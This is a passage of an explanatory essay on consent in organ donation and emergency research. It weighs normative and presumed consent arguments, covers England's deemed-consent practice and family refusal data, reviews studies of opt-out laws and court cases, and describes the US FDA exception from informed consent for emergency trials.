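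Saunders nevertheless let people opt out, even for bad reasons, just as patients may refuse treatment for bad reasons. This avoids a problem Estlund faced, which is that people's refusals about their own bodies seem binding even when it is wrong to refuse. But it means that Saunders applied the idea only to people who had stayed silent, whereas Estlund used it to cancel refusals.

Potts, Verheijde and colleagues object in *Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation* (2010) that a duty this strong would leave hardly anyone with a good reason to refuse, so the theory amounts to "mandatory consent". They call the resulting policy totalitarian. They also deny that donors are dead when surgeons remove their organs, which, if true, would count against opt-in donation after death as well. Manson finds the charge of totalitarianism odd, because an opt-out policy lets people refuse.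 He compares it to a dictator ordering everyone to cut down their trees for the state unless they would rather not.

Manson's own objection is more damaging. He asks whether surgeons need consent at all on Saunders's theory. If they do, the fact that someone ought to consent doesn't give surgeons permission. It may be wrong for a rich man to refuse a poor man something the rich man hardly uses, but the poor man still may not take it without permission. Saunders could strengthen the duty to consent until it overrides the need for permission. But he also lets people opt out, so the duty would be to consent unless one refuses, which is hardly a duty.

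If surgeons don't need consent, the theory becomes coherent, because organs are available by default and a refusal makes them unavailable. But consent then has almost no role, since the only person who could give it would be someone who had opted out and then changed her mind. Manson concludes that normative consent is not consent, and that the label hides how radical the proposal is. He sees something important in the idea that the dead don't need their organs and others do, but thinks supporters of the proposal should openly defend using organs without consent.

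### Deciding in the dead person's interest

Another model is emergency care, where a doctor who can't ask an unconscious patient acts in that patient's best interests. Perhaps a transplant team could do the same for someone who died without recording her wishes. The team would judge whether she was more likely to have wanted to donate or not, and act on that judgment.

Den Hartogh rejects this argument in *In the best interests of the deceased* (2011) because the two cases differ both in the interests at stake and in the nature of the right not to be treated without consent. Treatment could save the bleeding patient's life, but donation can at most fulfil a dead donor's wish. The patient also had no chance to decide about an accident that nobody foresaw, while the donor could have decided at any time in her adult life, and a government could have asked her to.

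The analogy may still justify steps short of removing organs. *Ethical Issues in Uncontrolled Donation After Circulatory Determination of Death* (2025), a review of the literature on donation after an unexpected and irreversible cardiac arrest, compares these steps with resuscitation. When a stranger collapses, paramedics start cardiopulmonary resuscitation based on what most people want, while somebody finds out what he would want. On the same reasoning, doctors might insert tubes and restart the flow of blood to a dead person's organs while they look for evidence of the person's wishes, since most of the population would like to donate. The literature is divided on whether a person's best interests can justify this. But the proposal is a sensible use of the forecast because it only keeps donation possible until somebody can find better evidence, whereas removing the organs would be irreversible.

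### A default that claims no consent

Some American states once went further without much notice. Florida allowed medical examiners, the officials who investigate causes of death, to remove corneas during an autopsy unless the family objected, and did not require them to find the family and ask. In one case the relatives were in a nearby room during the removal. Florida's highest court upheld the law in 1986, reasoning that it served the legitimate purpose of restoring sight to blind people. In Georgia, which had passed a similar law, corneal transplants rose from 25 in 1978 to more than 1,000 in 1984.

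The Institute of Medicine committee calls this routine removal and distinguishes it from presumed consent. Presumed consent rests on the claim that the decision belongs to the individual and that she has made it. Routine removal rests on the assumption that society has a claim on the bodies of the dead, or that people have an enforceable duty to provide organs, and it can work even if nobody knows about it. The committee found no evidence that the public widely understood the cornea laws. Citing the bioethicist Robert Veatch, it also suspected that some foreign systems called "presumed consent" were really routine removal.

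Several philosophers openly defend a default of this kind. Midtgaard and Albertsen (2021), in *Opt-Out to the Rescue*, grant that opt-out exploits people's inertia and raises real concerns about autonomy, but they think patients' needs outweigh these concerns. They start from Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who can save a drowning child by getting his trousers muddy. Most donors' organs will never be usable, so they change the example. The passer-by can now only pull one of several strings. One of the strings releases a lifebelt to someone else on the shore, who will throw it in. They think he still has to pull one. Donation would be a much greater sacrifice for a person with deep objections to it, so for her it is not an easy rescue, and the right to opt out protects her.

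*Consent ain't anything* (2016) defends a similar rule but keeps the word "consent", arguing that the absence of dissent is enough when people have a way to dissent. Pawel Lukow (2023), in *The ethical significance of consent to postmortem organ retrieval*, concludes that supporters of opt-in have the burden of proof. Bjørn Hol (2025), in *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation*, goes much further, arguing that dead bodies are mere things without interests or rights, which would justify taking organs whatever the person had said while alive.

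The obvious objection to opt-out donation is that a society may not take organs from its citizens, even after death, without asking them. In *Autonomy by Default*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts defaults in principle, and would automatically register voters and enrol poor children for free school meals. But he also imagines a tax authority that gives 1% of everyone's after-tax income to a charity unless they opt out. Large majorities in the United States and several European countries disapprove of charitable donations by default. Sunstein thinks opposition to both charitable and organ donation by default may rest on the principle that people should lose certain things only by actively agreeing to lose them. He says this principle is widely and deeply held, but doesn't say whether it is right.

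Anyone who rejects that principle still has reason to publicise the default, since the right to opt out can protect a religious objector only if she knows she has to use it. A forecast of what most people want adds little to this defence, because patients on the waiting list would need organs just as badly if only 40% of people were willing to donate.

### Counting the mistakes

The philosopher Michael Gill relies much more on a forecast in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation* (2004), where he argues that opt-out respects people's autonomy better than opt-in does, even if nobody has consented. Carl Cohen had already argued for presumed consent from each person's authority over their own body in *The Case for Presumed Consent to Transplant Human Organs After Death* (1992). In 1995, Veatch and Pitt spelled out the factual claim behind presumed-consent laws, that the people whose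 organs surgeons take "would have agreed had they been asked". This claim is false of some people, but Gill replies that opt-in also leads to mistakes about what people wanted, and more often.

Suppose 100 people die without leaving any record of their wishes, and 70 of them would have been willing to donate. An opt-in system takes organs from none of them, which goes against the wishes of the 70, while an opt-out system takes organs from all 100, which goes against the wishes of the other 30. Gill holds that taking organs from someone who didn't want to give them is no worse than failing to take them from someone who did. If so, opt-out is better because it makes 30 mistakes instead of 70. The philosopher Alexander Zambrano, who rejects this reasoning, calls it the Fewer Mistakes Argument.

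Many people will think that a wrongful removal is worse. The argument can allow for this by counting each wrongful removal as *w* times as bad as a wrongful non-removal. If *p* is the share of silent people who would have been willing, then the average wrong per person is *p* under opt-in and *w*(1 − *p*) under opt-out. Opt-out does less wrong when *p* > *w*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to:

*p* > *w*/(1 + *w*)

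| Weight of a wrongful removal (*w*) | Wrong under opt-in, if 70 of 100 are willing | Wrong under opt-out | Willing share that opt-out must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 70 | 300 | 90.9% |

If 70 in 100 people who recorded no choice are willing to donate, opt-out is the better policy as long as taking organs from an unwilling person is less than about 2.3 times as bad as failing to take them from a willing one. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should support switching to opt-out only if more than nine in ten of those people are willing.

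The test depends on how many silent people are willing to donate, which polls of the whole population don't measure. In Manson's British figures, 25 of every 100 people had registered, leaving 75 who had not. Assuming everyone on the register was willing, if 65% of the population was willing, then 40 of those 75 were, or 53%. If 90% was willing, then 65 of them were, or 87%. Opt-out passes the test at both percentages if *w* is 1 and fails at both if *w* is 10. If *w* is 2, the result depends on which poll is right. Making it easy to refuse would make opt-out more likely to pass, because some unwilling people would leave the silent group.

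Giving every wrongful removal the same weight also ignores differences between people. Enoch's distinction between a religious refusal and a fear of needles suggests that some wrongful removals are far worse than others. Suppose that, of the 30 unwilling people, 5 object out of deep commitment and 25 are merely squeamish. If a removal counts as 10 for each of the 5 and 1 for each of the 25, opt-out's total is 75, slightly worse than opt-in's 70. The committed objectors are also most likely to opt out if they know how, so a good information campaign might reverse the result again.

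### Whether the mistakes are of the same kind

The two mistakes may differ in kind, not only in size as this arithmetic assumes. A wrongful removal does something to a person's body that she didn't want, while a wrongful non-removal fails to do something she would have liked. Among the living, a surgeon who takes a man's kidney without his consent violates his rights, whereas a man who would gladly have given a kidney but was never asked has at most missed an opportunity. If the same is true of the dead, no number of missed opportunities need add up to one violation. In the formula, *w* then grows without limit and the required share approaches 100%.

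Gill accepts that living people have a right not to be interfered with without their explicit permission, but he denies that this rule can apply to brain-dead people, because somebody has to do something with their bodies whether or not they gave instructions. Saunders makes the same point about corpses, which "cannot simply be left to rot". Gill thinks that, since the body can't be left alone, respecting the person's autonomy can only mean treating the body as they wished, and both mistakes fail to do that.

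This reply weakens the objection without removing it. A critic can say that the need to bury or cremate the dead excuses only what disposal requires. Disposal doesn't require taking out a liver, so using one to benefit strangers still calls for permission. Sunstein's tax example supports the critic. If 70% of taxpayers would gladly give 1% of their income to charity, a default deduction would match more people's wishes than no deduction, yet few people would accept that as a sufficient reason for it.

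MacKay thinks Gill starts at the wrong moment, when the donor is already brain-dead and a surgeon has to decide. A registration policy applies to people who are alive and able to answer. MacKay gives the example of a surgeon, Dr Herrera, who knows that his patient Kim may need blood while she is unconscious during an operation. Dr Herrera has only just met her, and a fair number of people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses. He should ask her beforehand, even if most patients would accept the blood. MacKay argues that respect for autonomy requires asking in advance when doing so is not unreasonably burdensome, when the decision may really arise, and when people are likely to care about it. Organ donation meets all three conditions. So would a decision about releasing gene drive mosquitoes, if consulting the residents were not unreasonably burdensome.

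However hard a government tries, though, some people will die without having answered. Saunders notes that even mandated choice would need a rule for people who ignored the mandate. Hospitals therefore need a default, and leaving the organs in place is as much a default as taking them. This is the best case for choosing between defaults by counting mistakes, because either one relies on a guess about what the person wanted. But it applies only to people who can no longer answer, and it doesn't excuse a government that never asked them while they could.

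MacKay would allow surgeons to use the organs of someone who never registered but had clearly said that she wanted to donate, because her own words are evidence of what she wanted. If she had told no one her wishes, he thinks removal would not respect her autonomy. A survey finding that 70% of her compatriots would donate doesn't establish whether she was among them. He leaves open whether the needs of patients could justify removal anyway.

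## How opt-out donation works and what it has achieved

Since May 2020, English law has treated most adults as consenting to organ donation unless they said otherwise while alive. In practice, surgeons don't take organs based on silence alone, because a nurse must first speak to someone who knew the dead person. The Human Tissue Authority, which regulates donation, sets out the steps for hospital staff in *Code F* (2023).

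### One death in England

Suppose a 46-year-old woman has a bleed in the brain, and doctors in Leeds confirm that she is brain-dead. They keep her ventilator running while a specialist nurse finds out whether she can be a donor. The nurse first checks the NHS Organ Donor Register, where anyone in the United Kingdom can agree to donate all or some of their organs, or refuse. If the woman registered a decision or told her family about one, nobody may deem her to have consented, because she has already decided. A recorded refusal rules out donation unless her family knows that she later changed her mind. She could also have appointed someone to decide for her after her death.

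This woman did none of these things, so the nurse checks whether the presumption covers her. It doesn't cover anyone who was under 18, had lived in England for less than 12 months before dying, or had long been unable to understand the rule (for about a year, under the guidance). It also excludes prisoners, because they don't live in prison voluntarily. Staff have to apply these limits strictly. In one of the Authority's examples, a person moves to England on 17 January and dies on 15 January the next year, two days short of the 12 months. If the nurse has reasonable doubts about where someone lived, she has to ask a relative or close friend for consent instead.

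The presumption also covers only the more familiar transplants. Surgeons need express consent to transplant a face, a hand or a womb, and researchers need it to study any organ. This seems sensible, since a person who stayed silent about donating her kidneys has probably never thought about donating her face.

Next, the nurse explains to the family that the law allows donation and asks whether the woman ever said anything about it. Any close relative or long-standing friend may answer, and donation must stop if the answer would convince a reasonable person that the woman would have refused. The nurse considers how recent the information is, whether anyone else can confirm it, and whether it reflects the woman's view or the speaker's own. If a brother remembers her saying that she hated the idea, that is a reason to stop, but if he says that he hates it himself, the nurse should treat this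 as a family objection, which has no legal force.

Under the guidance, it is not enough for the family to show that the woman had never heard of the opt-out law. This makes it hard to describe the English system as tacit consent, which requires people to know that their silence will count as consent. Peter, the inattentive Austrian in MacKay's example, would also be a lawful donor in England, as long as he had a family and they didn't object.

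Families can't legally revoke a valid consent, whether the person gave it or the law deemed it. But the guidance for staff also says that consent permits donation without requiring it, and that the family's views will strongly influence what happens. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, says that donation under deemed consent can go ahead only with the family's support.

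In practice, English hospitals don't take organs on the basis of silence alone. If a patient recorded no decision and the nurse can't find any family or friends, the Authority advises against donation, even though the statute would allow it. Ministers promised this while Parliament was debating the bill, and the Authority decided that going ahead would put public confidence at too much risk. A registered donor without a family can still donate if doctors judge the medical risk acceptable.

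While doctors wait for an answer about consent, they may take only minimal steps to preserve organs inside the body, using the least invasive method. They must establish consent before they pump blood or fluid through the organs by machine. That rules out the proposal to restart a dead person's circulation before looking for evidence of their wishes.

### How families respond

Families often refuse. In the year to March 2026, deemed consent applied in 1,092 cases across the United Kingdom, and the family declined in 602 of them, or 55%. Another 167 families overruled a relative who had registered or expressed a wish to donate. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025) has a fuller breakdown for the year before:

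| What the patient had done | Conversations with families | Share that led to consent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to donate | 1,292 | 86.5% |
| Left no decision, and the presumption applied | 1,003 | 48.2% |
| Left no decision, and the presumption did not apply | 300 | 37.7% |
| Refused | 316 | 0% |

The presumption seems to make less difference than the patient's own decision. Consent was about ten percentage points more common where the presumption applied than where staff needed the family's permission, and that gap may have other causes, because the group needing family permission includes children. Consent was 38 points more common when the patient had agreed than when the law presumed agreement.

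To find out why, McLaughlin, Williams and colleagues interviewed relatives for *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England* (2024), an independent study funded by the government's health research institute. Most families still felt that the decision was theirs, despite the law. They generally accepted registration as a genuine choice, but not deemed consent. They tended to ask whether their relative would have wanted the surgery, rather than whether she would have wanted to save lives. Many also put their own values in place of hers, especially when she had left no decision.

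The family's power to refuse therefore protects a person who told only her sister that she objected, but it can also defeat the wishes of a person who recorded no decision and would gladly have donated. A refusal rate doesn't show how often each happens.

Surveys and registers can suggest how many people who registered no decision would be willing to donate. Jansen, Williment and colleagues (2022), in *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation*, reported that 42.3% of adults in England had registered a yes, 3.6% had registered a no, and 54.1% had registered nothing. McLaughlin and colleagues found that about 80% of the public supported donation in principle, but only 56% were willing to become donors. If everyone who had registered a yes was willing, the 80% figure implies that about 70% of adults who had registered nothing were willing too, while the 56% figure implies only about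 25%. Gill defends opt-out on the ground that it leads to fewer mistakes about what people wanted. If taking organs from an unwilling person is no worse than failing to take them from a willing one, an assumption that favours opt-out, the argument succeeds on the first estimate but still fails on the second.

The Netherlands did much more than England to ask people for their decision. Its opt-out bill passed the lower house by 75 votes to 74 and the senate by 38 to 36. The government then wrote to the 7 million adults who were not on its register. People who ignored two letters received a third telling them that the register would list them as having "no objection", which they could change at any time. This is close to what Saunders proposed. By the end of the process, 45% of Dutch adults had registered a yes, 31% had registered a no, and 24% were listed as having "no objection".

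The share of the Dutch who said yes is about the same as in England, but the share who said no is almost nine times as large. If English adults refused at the Dutch rate, roughly half of those now silent would be refusing. The two populations may differ, however. The Dutch had also received letters about donation under the old law, and Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) mention in *Does changing defaults save lives?* that many registered Dutch donors switched to a no when the country adopted opt-out. Still, the Dutch figures are a reason not to assume that English adults who stay silent are content.

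### England and Wales after the change

Before the English law began, NHS Blood and Transplant predicted that families would agree in 78% of cases under opt-out, compared with 73% if the law stayed the same. Its *Evaluation of the impact of opt out legislation on consent rates* (2023) tested the prediction on 1,161 conversations with families, starting two years after the change, and found an actual rate of 61%. After adjustment for factors such as the patient's ethnicity, religion and earlier decisions, the odds of consent were 29% lower than before the law.

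The law alone does not explain this decline. It came into force during the first COVID-19 lockdown, and the NHS had to cancel the last part of its publicity campaign. McLaughlin and colleagues think it very unlikely that the law caused the decline, and consent rates elsewhere in the UK support their view. In Northern Ireland, consent fell from 78.9% in 2020/21 to 64.9% in 2022/23, before its own opt-out law began in June 2023. In Wales, which had used opt-out since 2015, it fell from 69.1% in 2020/21 to 57.2% in 2024/25. Something was lowering consent across the UK, and any increase from opt-out was too small to offset it.

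The early results in Wales had looked better. According to *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation*, consent reached 61.0% in the first 18 months, up from a low of 45.8% in 2014/15. But it also rose in the rest of the United Kingdom, from 58.6% to 63.1%, so the Welsh recovery may have had little to do with the law. A later study, which McLaughlin and colleagues cite, followed Wales for 33 months and found a positive effect. Any effect doesn't seem to have lasted, because by 2024/25 the overall Welsh rate was slightly below England's 58.6%.

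Across the United Kingdom, the consent rate fell further, to 57% in 2025/26. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) recorded 1,429 deceased donors that year, barely more than the 1,397 recorded four years earlier, while the active waiting list grew from 6,260 to 8,280. A working group of the NHS and the health department concluded in January 2026 that legislation alone could not raise consent enough, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes* (2026).

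### Why researchers expected more

Much of the enthusiasm for opt-out goes back to a 2003 article by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. They asked 161 members of online bulletin boards to imagine moving to a state with a particular policy on organ donation and to confirm or change their donor status. Nearly twice as many ended up as donors when donation was the default. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that far more people counted as donors under opt-out.

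That comparison is striking but easy to misread, because the opt-out totals include everyone who did nothing. Austria could report 99.5% of its population as registered, compared with 36% in Germany, even if no Austrian had thought about the question. When Johnson and Goldstein looked at actual donations in 17 countries from 1991 to 2001, the advantage of opt-out was only 16%.

Steffel and colleagues reviewed the research that followed and concluded that presumed consent probably helps, as one factor among many. Most of the studies comparing countries found more deceased donors under opt-out, often by 15% to 40%, even after adjusting for things like wealth, religion and road deaths. But some of the studies were weak, including one that compared a single American hospital with a single Austrian one. Studies that followed one country over time had inconsistent results, and in Chile donation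 fell by 29% after the switch to opt-out.

Countries that choose opt-out also differ from those that don't in legal tradition and religion. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, compared 26 countries from 2002 to 2022. All five with English-style common law used opt-in. Ten of the 16 opt-out countries had Catholic majorities, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries (the Netherlands is counted in both groups). Opt-out countries had 6.86 more transplants per million people from deceased donors but 6.81 fewer from living donors, so the totals were almost identical. Felder and Abbasi attribute about half of the gap in living donation to the supply of organs from deceased donors, since a patient who can expect one has less need to ask a relative for a kidney.

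Spain's opt-out law may explain little of its high donation rate. Spain had 46.7 deceased donors per million people in 2022, far more than England, although *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* describes their legal frameworks as similar. McLaughlin and colleagues found that Spanish families are as involved in the decision as English ones. But Spanish hospitals use simpler paperwork, have more routes to donation and treat donation as an ordinary part of end-of-life care.

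### Countries that switched

A better test is to see what happens when a country changes its law. Researchers who have done this disagree about the effect, partly because they use different comparisons.

One approach is to compare a country's donation rates before and after it switched to opt-out. *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study that did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. It found neither a jump in deceased donation after the switch nor a gradual upward bend in the trend. Of the 39 countries that had changed their laws by the end of 2019, only these five had usable data. Many of the others had switched before the international database began in 1996, and some had practised presumed consent informally before passing a law.

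Another approach compares each country that switched to opt-out with a weighted average of countries that kept their laws. Researchers choose the weights so that the average matches the switching country's donation rate before the change. Any gap that opens afterward is an estimate of the law's effect. *Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* (2025) applied this method to 21 years of data and found that donation rates in Argentina and Wales were substantially higher than their matched averages.

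Both countries were also in the Max Planck study, which found no rise. The two results can both be true. If donation in Wales kept growing at its old pace while it slowed in otherwise similar countries, a researcher looking only at the Welsh trend would see no change, while one comparing Wales with those countries would see a gain. Whether the law caused that gain depends on whether donation in Wales would have slowed without it, which nobody can observe.

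Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, used a related method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in donation in six countries that switched between 2000 and 2023, and subtracted the change in 18 that kept opt-in. They also counted living donors, which most earlier studies had left out. Their estimates of the effect, in donors per million people per year, were as follows:

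| Country | Switched | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | 2005 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales | 2015 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England | 2020 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
| Netherlands | 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
| Scotland | 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The average rise in deceased donors, 1.21 or about 7%, could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.70 to a gain of 3.12. The average fall in living donors, 29%, is statistically significant. At three organs per deceased donor, the British average, 1.21 extra donors provide about 3.6 organs, fewer than the 4.59 lost from living donors. Organs from living donors also tend to last longer and work better.

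These estimates explain much of the disagreement between studies. Argentina and Wales gained about five deceased donors per million, while England lost about three. Looking only at the first two suggests that opt-out works, but the average across all six shows very little effect. Governments also tend to make other changes when they switch to opt-out. England paid for 27 more specialist nurses, and the Dutch spent nearly €40 million on letters and publicity. A study of the switch therefore measures the combined effect of the new law, these other changes and whatever else happened that year.

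The fall in living donors should be interpreted with some caution. It was significant on its own only in England, the Netherlands and Scotland, which all switched during the pandemic, when hospitals postponed many operations. If living donation recovered more slowly in those three than in the opt-in countries, the method would attribute the difference to the law. The estimated fall in England also looks especially large. The United Kingdom now has about 14 living donors per million people. If England is near that average, the estimate implies that it would have had about 21 without the law, or 50% more.

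Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that living donation fell because people think opt-out has solved the shortage and so feel less need to volunteer. They tested this idea with a survey of 435 people and three randomised experiments. In the survey, Austrians were less willing than Germans to donate an organ while alive to a friend or a stranger, but just as willing to donate one to a close relative. But altruistic donations made up only 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019/20, so even if all of them had stopped, living donation would have fallen by about 10%, not 29%. Either relatives have also become less willing to donate, which the survey didn't find, or something else caused much of the drop.

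On current evidence, switching to opt-out may add a few deceased donors per million people in some countries, but a government can't rely on that increase. The effect on living donors is worrying but still uncertain.

### Brazil's reversal

Brazil tried a much stronger presumption. A 1997 law made every adult a donor unless their identity card or driving licence identified them as a non-donor. Surgeons did not need to ask the family. Many Brazilians distrusted the hospitals and feared that doctors would declare them dead too quickly, and large numbers rushed to register as non-donors. Doctors' organisations opposed the law, and many doctors kept asking families. In October 1998, less than a year after the law took effect, the government restored the family's say where the dead person had left no recorded wish. Legislators abolished the presumption in 2001.

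Brazil's experience shows that a presumption can be legally valid and still useless if the doctors who are supposed to rely on it refuse to. It doesn't prove that a strict opt-out system must fail, because Brazil had other problems, including poor access to health care. But the risk that doctors will refuse makes England's promise not to proceed without the family's support more reasonable, even though some organs are lost as a result.

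### Officials who did not look

Florida's highest court had upheld that state's cornea law, but federal courts later took a different view of similar laws elsewhere.

A hospital in Ohio asked Deborah Brotherton whether she would donate her dead husband's organs. She refused because he had disliked the idea, and the hospital recorded her refusal. The coroner's office then had his corneas removed during the autopsy. Ohio law allowed this if the coroner knew of no objection, and the office's practice was not to look at the hospital's papers or ask the family. In *Brotherton v. Cleveland* (1991), a federal appeals court held that Brotherton had a legally protected interest in her husband's body, and that the state could not take his corneas without first giving her a fair procedure.

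Another federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Newman v. Sathyavaglswaran* (2002). Relying on a California law much like Ohio's, the Los Angeles coroner's office had taken the corneas of two dead children without telling their parents. The court held that the parents could sue for being deprived of their property without due process.

Presumed consent has a weakness, because if the presumption holds until someone has evidence of an objection, people who want the organs have a reason not to look for any. Saunders's surgeon carelessly failed to check the register, but the Ohio coroner's office had a policy of not checking for objections. English guidance tries to prevent this by requiring nurses to take all reasonable steps to find someone who knew the patient. Without such a duty, the right to object gives people little protection.

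The European Court of Human Rights dealt with the same problem in two cases against Latvia. In *Petrova v. Latvia* (2014), surgeons had removed the kidneys and spleen of a young man who died after a car accident. His mother learned of this about nine months later. Latvian law gave close relatives a right to express their wishes but left unclear whether the hospital had to find them and ask. The court held that the law was too vague to protect her from arbitrary treatment, and that this violated her right to respect for private life.

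In *Elberte v. Latvia* (2015), a forensic expert checked the passport of a man who had died in a car accident for a stamp recording an objection, found none, and removed some of the membrane around his brain. The tissue went to a company in Germany that turned such material into medical implants. At the funeral, the man's widow saw that his legs were tied together but did not know why. She learned of the removal about two years later, from a criminal investigation. The court again found a violation of private life, and also held that the widow's distress and uncertainty amounted to degrading treatment.

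Neither court ruled that opt-out systems are unlawful. In all four cases, the judges protected the relatives, who had their own interests and could bring a claim. The dead man in Ohio had objected himself, but his widow won the case on the basis of her own rights. These judgments would do little to protect someone who told only a neighbour that she objected and then died without close family.

### The laws in 2026

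All four nations of the United Kingdom now have opt-out laws. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports* gives the starting dates as 2015 in Wales, 2020 in England, 2021 in Scotland and 2023 in Northern Ireland. Jersey and Guernsey have also switched. The same page lists the Isle of Man as still preparing to switch, though the campaign group Humanists UK says the island's law came into force in 2026.

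Ireland joined them in 2025. Nearly 65,000 people opted out in a little over a year, according to Mc Donagh's *Almost 65,000 people add names to opt-out register for organ donation*. Opt-outs peaked at almost 4,000 a day just after the law took effect and have slowed considerably since.

Swiss voters approved opt-out in a referendum in May 2022, but Switzerland had not yet switched when Güntürkün and colleagues published their study in October 2025. Germany also still had an opt-in system then. Its parliament had rejected opt-out in January 2020, and supporters have since revived the proposal. In the United States, several states had considered presumed consent by 2019, according to Steffel and colleagues, but none had adopted it as a general rule for organ donation.

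## The American rule for emergency research without consent

An organ donor could have decided in advance, but a patient in cardiac arrest usually couldn't. By the time she qualifies for a trial, she is unconscious, doctors have minutes to act, and her family may be miles away. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, a review of attitudes to such research, cites a British intensive-care trial in which only 2.6% of participants could give informed consent themselves. Unlike the donor, the patient is alive, so a bad experiment could kill her. But without experiments, doctors may go on using treatments that don't work.

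### Why emergency treatments went untested

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States. According to FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent; Proposed Rule* (1995), about 350,000 Americans a year had a sudden cardiac arrest. In some large cities as few as 1% to 3% survived to leave hospital, and the highest survival rates were only around 25%. Raising survival by one percentage point would have saved about 3,500 more lives a year. Yet doctors had developed standard resuscitation largely from theory, and they struggled to get approval to test it on patients who couldn't consent.

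Doctors at one institution disagreed about whether to give a high dose of epinephrine (adrenaline) in cardiac arrest. Their review board refused to approve a trial that would have assigned the doses at random, so the dose a patient got still depended on who treated them. Patients ran much the same risks as trial participants would have, but nobody could learn from the results.

### From a workaround to a rule

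Since 1981, FDA had allowed some experimental treatment without consent, but only if no recognised treatment gave the patient an equal or better chance of survival. This rule suited a doctor trying a last resort on a dying patient better than it suited a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance. If investigators had to certify that a new drug was each patient's best hope, they could hardly justify giving half the patients something else. FDA let a few trials go ahead by interpreting the rule generously. Research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services also had to meet the department's own regulations. These let review boards waive consent only if the research added no more than minimal risk, and boards often concluded that emergency trials added more.

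Some boards had got around the problem by allowing deferred consent, in which researchers asked for agreement after the treatment. When FDA learned of this in 1993, it objected that people who hear about a drug only after receiving it had no chance to refuse it, so they can't have consented. In August, the federal office that oversaw research ethics told boards that deferred consent did not count as informed consent.

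This left many researchers with no lawful way to run their trials. Industry representatives met FDA officials that year, and emergency doctors and neurologists wrote to protest. In May 1994, a congressional subcommittee chaired by Representative Ron Wyden heard evidence that contradictory federal rules were holding up research. That October, a coalition of medical and patient organisations drafted recommendations for a waiver, and in January 1995 the FDA and the National Institutes of Health held a public forum. Most speakers wanted a waiver with safeguards. A minority argued that nobody may assume acutely ill patients would choose to join a trial, and that leaving them out respects their autonomy.

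FDA published its proposal in September 1995 and received about 90 comments. Most were favourable, but 16 opposed the rule, and some compared it to American radiation experiments on people who had not consented, or to research in Nazi Germany. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) answered the comments and announced the final rule on 2 October 1996. The Department of Health and Human Services issued a matching waiver the same day, so that one standard would cover research under either set of regulations.

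FDA had expected about 20 applications a year. Sponsors registered only 41 trials in the first 20 years, according to *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026). Even so, *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* reports that more than 40,000 patients were enrolled over 25 years. Some federal agencies are stricter than FDA. The Department of Veterans Affairs doesn't allow the waiver, according to *Research in Emergency Settings*, guidance from the University of California, San Francisco. The Department of Defense allows it only with its Secretary's approval.

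### What a review board must find

The RSI trial, which Lewis and colleagues were describing, shows how the rule works in practice. Between April 2022 and August 2025, it enrolled 2,365 critically ill adults at six American hospitals who needed a breathing tube in an emergency. Doctors usually give a drug to make the patient unconscious before inserting the tube, and the two common choices are etomidate and ketamine. Etomidate suppresses the stress hormone cortisol for one to three days, and some doctors suspected that this suppression caused deaths. Ketamine can occasionally cause a severe drop in blood pressure. Earlier trials had given conflicting results (DeMasi, Imhoff and colleagues, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for a Multicenter Randomized Trial of Ketamine*, 2025).

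*Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, in the government's online eCFR, gives the rule's current text and lists no amendment since 1996. Before a trial can start, a review board must find that the trial meets every condition, and a doctor not involved in the trial must agree.

The patients' lives must be in danger, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers must need a trial to find out what works. Researchers therefore can't skip consent to study a sprained ankle just because the emergency room is busy, or withhold a treatment that already works well. Around 30% of patients who need an emergency breathing tube die before leaving hospital. According to VUMC News, from the university medical centre that led the trial, doctors had used both RSI drugs for more than 40 years, but no large trial had shown which was better. Some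 researchers want to relax this requirement. *Pain Management Research in Prehospital Settings* argues for allowing studies of conditions that may not threaten life, such as pain after an injury, when asking for consent is impractical.

**Getting consent must not be feasible.** This requires three conditions. The patients' medical condition must prevent them from consenting. Treatment must have to start before a legally authorised representative, such as a husband, could consent. There must also be no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance, so researchers can't wait for people to collapse if they could have asked them the week before. For example, if an operation has a known, severe complication, FDA says it may be feasible to ask patients before surgery whether they would join a trial of a treatment for it. If the board agrees that this is feasible, only those who say yes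 may take part. Patients who don't answer are left out, unlike in opt-out donation, where silence counts as consent.

The research must offer **a prospect of direct benefit** to the patient. She must need some intervention, animal and other preliminary studies must suggest that the experimental one could help her, and its risks must be reasonable compared with those of her condition and of standard care. This requirement protects a helpless patient from researchers who only want to learn from her. FDA's draft required that participation be in the patients' interests, but the agency dropped the phrase after commenters pointed out that a review board can't know all the interests of people it has never met.

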